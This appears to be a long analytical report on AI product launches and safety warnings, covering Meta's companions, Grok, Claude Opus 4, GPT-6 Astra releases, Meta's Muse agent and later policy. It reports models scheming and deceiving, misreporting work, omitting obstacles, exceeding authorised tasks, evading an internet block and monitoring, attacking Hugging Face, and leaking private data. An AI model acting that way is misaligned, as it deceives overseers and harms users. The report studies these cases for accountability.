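The objections at Meta, unlike the complaint about Bing, reached people who understood them. Meta's staff knew that the companions could have sexual conversations, and some of their colleagues were building them for romance. Since the people arguing about the product agreed on what it could do, another evaluation would not have settled whether a 16-year-old should have a chatbot as a romantic partner.

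Some of what Zuckerberg reportedly wanted is defensible. Adults can lawfully talk about sex with a fictional adult, and a company that forbids this is imposing its own taste. Very broad rules could also stop a chatbot from answering a teenager's sensible question about contraception or a first relationship. But answering that question is different from playing the teenager's partner. "Choice and non-censorship" is also a poor argument against parental controls, which would have given parents a choice without restricting adults.

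Tests could have helped with the narrower question of whether Meta could enforce the limits it chose. If a company permits romance but forbids explicit talk, the model has to detect when a long conversation has gradually moved from one to the other. Banning romance for minors leaves more room for error, because a conversation that gets past that ban is still some way from the worst content. Meta could have measured how often its companions broke each limit when users pushed them.

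Meta also had to know how old its users were. At a separate trial in Los Angeles, Zuckerberg said that "a meaningful number of people who lie about their age" made the ban on under-13s hard to enforce, according to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*. A companion with looser rules for adults has the same problem with teenagers who claim to be adults. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, reports that the state had 195,453 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. If one more teenager had registered as an adult for every 20 of those users, nearly 10,000 teenagers in New Mexico would have had the adult version.

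Parental controls would not have solved this, since they work only if Meta knows that an account belongs to a child. Their advantage is that a parent who has switched a chatbot off doesn't have to rely on it to detect unsuitable conversations.

### What reporters found after the release

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published the results of its tests of Meta's chatbots. According to Reuters, the chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual roleplay that was open to users of all ages. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors and that, according to the Journal, Zuckerberg had wanted looser safeguards. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers.

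The tests show that these conversations were possible, but not how many real users had them. They are still a problem for Stone's defence. If Zuckerberg directed in February 2024 that adults should not have under-18 characters for romance, Meta's product was still breaking his rule more than a year later, and part of the problem was a failure to enforce a restriction that he and the safety staff had agreed on.

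In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's official guidelines for its chatbots described it as "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". This was worse than a chatbot breaking a good rule by accident, because the rule itself permitted the behaviour. Such a rule is roughly what one would expect after the March 2024 exchange about romance chatbots for under-18s.

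Meta gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. It told Reuters that the document granting this approval was in error and that it was changing its policies. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy, and that Meta had removed them. But hypothetical cases in guidelines are there to help staff decide which answers are acceptable, so an example that permits romantic talk with a child has much the same effect as a rule. Meta did not identify who approved the wording in either explanation.

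Meta announced in October 2025 that it was building new parental controls for its AI characters, about 19 months after the employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for them. In January 2026, the week before the internal messages became public, the company suspended teenagers' access to the characters until the new version was ready. Meta told Engadget it was "delivering on our promise of parental controls", but the trial was also due to begin within weeks, and either could explain the timing. The pause shows that Meta could block teenagers' access without withdrawing the characters from adults.

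### The tests of an unreleased product

Evidence at the trial also showed that a Meta product had failed nearly 70 per cent of red-team tests for child exploitation, according to the February 2026 Axios article *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found*. Because Meta had not released the product, the figure doesn't apply to the companions that teenagers had been using since 2024.

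The result also does not mean that 70 per cent of ordinary conversations would have gone wrong, because red teamers choose prompts to provoke failures. It is still a strong reason to hold a product back, since people who want to exploit a chatbot will also try to make it fail. If Meta kept the product from the public because of the tests, its process worked better here than it had with the companions.

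### How far the verdict concerned chatbots

On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. They found 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

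Chatbots were at most a small part of Torrez's case, which grew out of an undercover investigation in which agents posed as children on social media and recorded the sexual approaches they received. According to CBS News, jurors considered whether Zuckerberg, Davis and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had misled users with particular statements about safety. Davis's public assurances were therefore at issue, although she had privately supported Sinha's objection. The jurors also had a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including trouble enforcing its age limit and the amount of content about teenage suicide. CBS News does not mention chatbots among them.

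Meta's defence at the opening of the trial was also about disclosure. Its side argued, "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*.

Jurors probably heard about the red-team tests. Axios followed that testimony through Courtroom View Network, which films trials and says on its page for the case, *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), that it covers only proceedings held in front of the jury. But none of the $375 million is a penalty for the companions themselves, and the verdict is not a finding that Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff.

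The second phase of the trial, in May, had no jury. Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community) and what Meta should do about it. On 6 August he ruled against the company and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people. He cut the state's proposed plan from 15 years to five and reduced the amount because other social media companies shared responsibility.

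Only four of the 201 numbered paragraphs in Biedscheid's judgment concern chatbots. In one, he cites Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexual conversations. In another, he criticises Meta because it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as intended, even though it had argued at length that teenagers often got around its safety tools. He thought Meta should have expected misuse.

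He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The restriction on adults is very close to what Sinha had asked for in January 2024. The restriction on under-18s goes further than the limit Zuckerberg reportedly favoured, because it covers romance as well as explicit talk, and older teenagers as well as younger ones.

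Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because this would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. He raised neither objection to the chatbot limits. Meta's own system produces a chatbot's replies, so the company would find it harder to describe them as someone else's content. He made no finding about what Zuckerberg decided in 2024.

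Meta said after both phases that it would appeal. Ethan Davis, its head of global litigation strategy, argued that the spring verdicts against it in New Mexico and California threatened free speech and that Section 230 should have barred the cases, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. The chatbot limits last for five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Torrez counted the limits among the most important parts of the ruling. The two sums total $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion, so the required changes may matter more to the company than the money.

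### xAI's Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that is also part of his social network, X. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that users could make sexual images of children or celebrities with its AI tools, and that these images might break the law. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and two people described these warnings.

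The article does not date the warnings precisely, so it is unclear how many came before xAI built its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. By then, the company had other evidence of the problem. A June 2025 post on X complaining that Grok would undress women in photographs had received more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator often saw such requests from spring 2025 onwards and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them. This is only one worker's estimate, but even a much lower rate would have been a serious warning before xAI opened the tools to everyone with an X account.

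The warnings may also have failed to get from X to xAI. Two people said X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, and three senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures in early December. At Meta, the surviving messages suggest that executives knew about the objections and decided which to accept. The accounts of events at X describe warnings to management but don't establish who, if anyone, considered them before the December release.

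The companions are a clearer example of a deliberate choice. In 2025, within weeks of Musk becoming a constant presence at xAI's offices, the company released Ani, an animated character. The Post obtained Ani's instructions, in which xAI told it to be jealous, be sexually forward and demand the user's attention. xAI had earlier asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual material. The waiver alarmed some of them, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not describe a specific objection to Ani before its release. They report that Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot.

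The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok's image tools produced three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that it would refuse to make anything illegal. If adversarial prompts produced something unexpected, he said, "we fix the bug immediately". His statement about nudity doesn't address the nonprofit's broader claim about sexualised images.

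Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's questions about the internal warnings. Some people mistook a message from Grok for an official response. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that the chatbot's "apology" for an image of two young girls was written at a user's request. It is therefore not an admission by xAI, and its statement that the company was reviewing its safeguards is not evidence that it was.

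In January 2026 the company limited image generation to paying customers. X then announced that it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app. In April X's safety team said that it prohibited people from using its tools to undress real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, a weaker source, relays a later report that such material was still on Grok's website and disappeared shortly after reporters asked about it.

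## Launches that warnings delayed, narrowed or stopped

Warnings changed some releases between May 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic altered a model after outside testers advised against deploying it. OpenAI restricted one model, cancelled another and repaired a third. Meta held back a personal assistant for about five months. Comparing these cases with the launches that went ahead may help explain why some warnings have an effect.

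### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through its development. Apollo reported that when deception would help the snapshot reach a goal, it "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model". Apollo advised against both internal and public use, though it did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through such deception.

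Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour. They said it was mostly because the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, which they had not yet fixed when Apollo tested it. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts, so the explanation is plausible. But Anthropic said the fault accounted for the findings "largely but not entirely", and it apparently did not ask Apollo to repeat the tests on the final version. Customers therefore had an outside assessment only of the unreleased snapshot, and had to take Anthropic's word that the released model was better.

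Anthropic described its tests in a system card that, for the first time, included a detailed assessment of alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend. Fortune (2025) noted that the company published Apollo's advice with the launch, when critics were faulting Google and OpenAI for late or missing model reports.

The advice may have disrupted Anthropic's plans very little, because the snapshot was unfinished and the company would have kept training it anyway. Nothing suggests that the advice postponed the launch. The case is good evidence that a company can publish an outside tester's advice against release, but it does little to show that such advice can stop a finished product.

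### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had defined its Critical cybersecurity threshold before it tested GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

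In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found ways to break into both. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

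OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It had already paused some training for two weeks because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. It postponed a larger training run for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that the company isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model.

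OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI warned other users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's main rivals, Anthropic and Google, also kept their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users.

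The threshold made the result hard to dismiss, but OpenAI still had to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough. In tests where people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI was relying on its other protections to catch the rest. It did not say in its announcement whether the chief executive or a designee had accepted the remaining risk.

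Later in September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* stresses that the attacks took place in simulations, not on real systems. According to The Next Web, AISI tested a pre-release version without the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block harmful activity.

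AISI's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI had given Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks with off-limits decoy targets. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The difference between OpenAI's tasks and AISI's probably explains the disagreement, since a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to avoid others. Safeguards can't explain it, because neither test used the full production set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's alignment tests, so OpenAI had some of AISI's results when it released the model.

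eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra behaved better than Sol in alignment tests but was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra's release because of its cyber rating, but went ahead despite the monitoring result.

### The cancelled release and its replacement

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking the user.

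Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also described a trade-off OpenAI faced when it made the model less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Such a model may also keep going when it should stop and ask, so OpenAI could not simply train for more persistence.

This time OpenAI had test results for the behaviour itself, which it had lacked before the April 2025 update. The fault was again outside the catastrophic risks covered by the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI held the model to some other standard. Jain explained that standard only in general terms, and none of these reports names the person who made the decision.

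The timing made cancellation more damaging to OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the news came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But a launch would have been risky too. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model had got around an internet block during training. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI's leaders may have cancelled the release because they thought it unsafe, feared the reaction, or both.

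OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it replaced the cancelled model, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on which day in October the cancelled model was due. OpenAI still had interested investors after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

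GPT-6.2 still had a related fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a page titled "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes their scores less trustworthy. GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on the cancelled GPT-6.1, but checking this would require comparing their scores on the same tests.

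An outside evaluator got OpenAI to fix a different problem before that launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of how the model answered requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported on 30 October that an early variant rarely refused these requests when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were off. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request in the test without those classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have encountered the fault only if another protection had failed. The repair took at most a week, and SecureBio mentions no delay to the launch.

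### Meta's Muse agent

Meta's Muse assistant can use a person's other apps to send emails, make purchases and book travel. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a republished Reuters report, quotes Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, as saying that the company delayed the release in April 2026 to make it more secure. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, after deciding that the assistant had "cross[ed] the threshold" for safety, security, privacy and performance.

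Mark Zuckerberg wrote a week later that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months" because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". In the post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he argued that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful, because people won't use an agent that ignores their wishes and companies are liable for harm. Neither he nor Shah said which fault or test result led to the delay, so it is unclear how specific the warning was.

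Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch. Internal posts seen by Reuters described the agent uploading sensitive information without permission. In another case, it got around its guardrails and exposed private photos when someone asked it to identify toys at a child's birthday party. Muse therefore counts both as a delayed launch and as one that went ahead despite warnings.

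In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse since its release. The Straits Times republished the investigation as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee received two bank balances that were not his, though he had never discussed banking with Muse. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said the model had made up much of the information that appeared to be leaked. Reuters could not establish whether the information was leaked or made up.

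It got firmer evidence on another complaint. Working with the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, it confirmed that Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop through permissions granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Apple then blocked the method Muse had used on its laptops.

These reports don't show that the delay was useless, because five months of extra work may have removed much worse faults. But they weaken Zuckerberg's argument about incentives, because people downloaded Muse more than 10 million times despite its faults, and about a quarter of those who set up an account returned each day. Meta's terms of service also hold users responsible for what the agent does.

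### How these cases compare with the others

| Product | Outcome | Form of the warning | Decision owner | Cost of waiting | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Changed, then released | Outside report; staff findings | Anthropic; no person named | None known | Apollo's advice, at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Delayed and restricted | Test scores; expert assessment | Chief executive or designee | Several weeks; limits on use | Critical rating, before launch |
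| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancelled | Test results | OpenAI; no person named | 17–47 days until GPT-6.2 | The kinds of fault |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Repaired, then released | Outside report | Chief executive or designee | A week at most | Outside test results |
| Muse, 2026 | Delayed, then released despite new warnings | Unspecified security concerns; staff reports | Meta; no person named | About five months | The delay, at launch |
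| Bing Chat, 2023 | Released | User's complaint | Microsoft; no person named | Part of its lead over Google | The India test, after reporters asked |
| Bard, 2023 | Released | Reviewers' recommendation | Unnamed senior leaders | Falling further behind Microsoft | That Bard could be wrong |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Released | Staff requests for more time | Company leaders | Missing the date before Google's event | System card, three months later |
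| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Released | Testers' unease | "We" | Probably little | Testers' doubts, a week later |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | Released | Written staff objections | Zuckerberg, reportedly, for part of the dispute | Unknown | Little before a court filing |
| Grok's image tools, 2025 | Released | Staff warnings | Unknown | Unknown | No reply about the warnings |

A threshold set beforehand seems to have helped with GPT-6 Astra, because nobody had to argue that advanced hacking ability mattered. But a threshold works only if the company measures the right fault and gets the result before launch. OpenAI also had thresholds when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but the disputed persuasion score came too late to affect that decision, and no threshold covered the flattery in the April 2025 update.

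Naming the person who decides on a launch makes it easier to hold them responsible, but they may still choose to take the risk. Zuckerberg is the most clearly identified decision-maker in the launches that went ahead, and he reportedly wanted looser rules than his staff had proposed.

Apollo and SecureBio each gave OpenAI or Anthropic a written finding before release, while the model could still be changed. In 2024, METR and Apollo examined GPT-4o only after the text version was public. Access doesn't guarantee that an outside tester has influence, and OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 red team. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of its own tests.

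A recent public incident may make executives more cautious. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. But Google released Bard in March 2023, a month after Bing Chat's threats were widely reported. Google may have found that incident less persuasive than one of its own because it happened to a competitor.

In some cases, the companies also had easier alternatives to launching. Anthropic could keep training an unfinished model, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a successor. This may explain their caution, but OpenAI could just as easily have kept the old GPT-4o for another week in April 2025 instead of releasing the update.

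Eleven cases are too few to tell which of these things mattered. Suppose someone compares the cases on ten features that have no effect, each present in five of the eleven. Any one feature has about a 7 per cent chance of appearing in at least four of the five cases where a warning changed the release. If the features are independent, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will do so and create a false pattern.

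The real cases are even less informative than that, because they are not independent. Three of the five changed releases came from OpenAI in autumn 2026, when it was responding to the same incidents. It would be more useful to compare many decisions inside one company, including some where similar warnings led to different outcomes.

### The warnings that nobody hears about

Reporters and lawyers usually start with a failure and look for someone who predicted it. They have little reason to search the files of a launch that went well. The public record therefore overstates how often warnings are correct.

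A hypothetical company makes 100 launches, and four go badly wrong. Somebody raised a warning before each of those four, but also before 36 launches that caused no serious harm.

| | Went badly wrong | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No warning | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Only four of the 40 warnings came before a failure, so if each warning is treated as a prediction that the launch will fail, nine out of ten were wrong. A reporter who investigates the four failures without knowing about the other 36 warnings will find an ignored warning every time and may conclude that the company should have known.

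Quiet cancellations distort the record in the opposite direction, because they remove warnings that may have been right. Suppose the company also cancelled ten other products after warnings. The share of its 50 warnings that were correct could then be anywhere from 8 per cent (four warnings), if none of the ten would have failed, to 28 per cent (14 warnings), if all of them would have. Nobody can tell where in that range the true figure lies, because the cancelled products never reached the public.

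Outsiders hear about cancelled launches mainly when a company had already planned a release, as with GPT-6.1, or when former staff talk, as they did about Google's decision not to release its Meena chatbot to the public. Executives may also mention a delay when it supports their argument, as Zuckerberg did with Muse when he argued that companies could slow down on their own without calling on others to do the same.

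System cards are a partial remedy, because developers publish them at or soon after launch, before anyone knows how the release will turn out. The GPT-6.2 card, for example, recorded the model's tendency to leave out obstacles. Researchers could collect such findings from many releases and count how often trouble followed, but they would still miss cancelled products and any warnings that developers left out of the cards.

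## What companies and lawmakers changed afterwards

When OpenAI explained its sycophantic ChatGPT update in May 2025, it promised specific changes to how it decides on launches. Outsiders can check some of these promises against the system cards and announcements the company has published since. Legislators were also writing rules for frontier AI developers, though they focused mostly on disasters.

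### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, and would act on testers' impressions even if an A/B test looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, fuller announcements of updates and, "in some cases", an alpha phase in which volunteers would try a model before launch.

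| Promise | Evidence since | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval of behaviour | System cards give test scores, not approvals | Not verifiable |
| Behaviour problems can block a launch | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled; GPT-5.1 released despite a slightly worse result | Partly kept |
| Testers' impressions can block a launch despite good A/B tests | No reported case | Not verifiable |
| Sycophancy evaluations | Scores published for GPT-5 | Kept for GPT-5 |
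| Opt-in alpha phase | Early access for partners, which is not the same thing | Not verifiable |
| Fuller release notes | Weaknesses disclosed for some updates; one set of scores came 24 days after the update | Partly kept |

The promise about sycophancy has the best evidence of being kept. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test of how sycophantically each model answered a fixed set of messages, a kind of measurement the company lacked in April. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

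But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same automated grader scored the tests, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to give answers that the grader scores highly, much as the April update had learned to give answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. An independent measure of sycophancy would settle whether this happened.

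OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after they protested at losing it, although it had scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement. The decision shows that a poor behaviour score was not enough to keep a popular model off the market, though it did not strictly break the promise, which concerned new launches.

Later evidence on sycophancy is more limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no heading for it in the table of contents, though OpenAI may still test for it privately or report the results elsewhere.

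### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI went beyond its May list in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It had already tested for suicide and self-harm.

The first results from the new tests revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with its replacement of 3 October. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August model gave acceptable answers 50.7 per cent of the time and the October model 97.6 per cent. On mental health, the figures were 27.3 and 92.6 per cent. OpenAI scored the August model retrospectively because the tests did not exist when it launched. The company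 chose test cases that its models handled badly, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, although they were comparing the October model with GPT-4o. They judged that it gave 42 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. An A/B test with 20,000 users would include only about 30 such users, so difficult test cases prepared in advance are much more useful for detecting this problem.

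OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.1, on 12 November 2025, 16 days after announcing the new tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the more conversational version, Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance. Early A/B measurements suggested the same, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released Instant anyway and said it was investigating.

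That decision is defensible, because Instant still did better than the August model, and a company that blocked every release with a small decline would also block many improvements. But OpenAI did not say how large a decline would have stopped the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the emotional reliance test could block a release or only tracked progress.

OpenAI again went ahead with mixed evidence when it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, but this time it published the unfavourable results. It reported that the model did worse on some offline safety tests, but that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. The Decoder noted that the model was worse than its direct predecessor at avoiding disallowed content.

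OpenAI now also tests its models with simulated users, who respond to what the model writes and try to draw it into bad answers over a long conversation. GPT-5.5 did better in these tests than GPT-5.1 Thinking. It kept to OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in 98.1 per cent of its messages, up from 85.7 per cent, and to the policy on mental health in 98.1 per cent, up from 75.3 per cent.

### Blocking launches and announcing updates

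The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. OpenAI has also begun to test models' behaviour before its own staff use them. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, and an initial period of restricted use, before making the model more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

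But OpenAI had test results showing the faults in GPT-6.1. The harder promise to keep was to hold back a model when experienced testers dislike something about it, even if it scores well and pleases users. No such case is public, though OpenAI may have kept the promise several times by quietly repairing a model before anyone outside knew of it.

The promise of an alpha phase "in some cases" is just as hard to judge, because it is almost impossible to break. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, but did not describe this as an open call for volunteers. Partners busy with their own work may miss what a lonely user would notice.

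OpenAI has become more open about changes in its models' conversational style than it was in April 2025. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant, it told users that the update concerned "tone, relevance, and conversational flow" (quoted in VentureBeat) and that benchmarks do not always detect such problems.

### What safety frameworks leave out

None of these behaviour tests is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness section of the GPT-5.5 system card has more than 20 pages on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement and the safeguards against them. The card covers emotional reliance in one row of a table under "Health".

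OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry, so it applied the safeguards it reserves for that level. In the same document, however, it responded to the decline on emotional reliance by committing to investigate and improve.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* criticises the April 2025 launch by comparing it with OpenAI's public commitments, including the framework's statement that "we build for safety at every step". This is a fair criticism of the company's rhetoric, but the framework's thresholds cover only dangerous capabilities, so they would not have stopped the update.

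One reason to keep these matters apart is that people broadly agree a chatbot should not help build a biological weapon, but they dispute where warmth becomes unhealthy attachment. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. That level of agreement makes a precise threshold hard to defend, but it is enough to identify the worst answers and set a limit on them.

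OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. Like Meta's limits, these rules work only if the company can tell which users are teenagers.

### Clauses about competitors

Even for the risks they cover, frameworks can allow a company to relax its safety requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

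Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

This argument has some force for capabilities such as designing a virus, since holding back a second dangerous model achieves little once anyone can use the first. It has almost none for faults in how a chatbot treats its users, such as flattery, because fixing ChatGPT would protect its users even if a rival's chatbot kept flattering its own.

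OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's because it depends on a competitor's release and requires an announcement, while Anthropic's depends on the company's own estimate of its lead. If several developers are close together, each can honestly conclude that it has no significant lead, so none of them pauses.

### Legal duties at the point of launch

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of very large models. He signed SB 53 the following year. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first US law regulating frontier developers.

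SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law protects some employees who report such dangers, but it does not require a regulator to approve the release.

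New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version closer to California's disclosure rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028.

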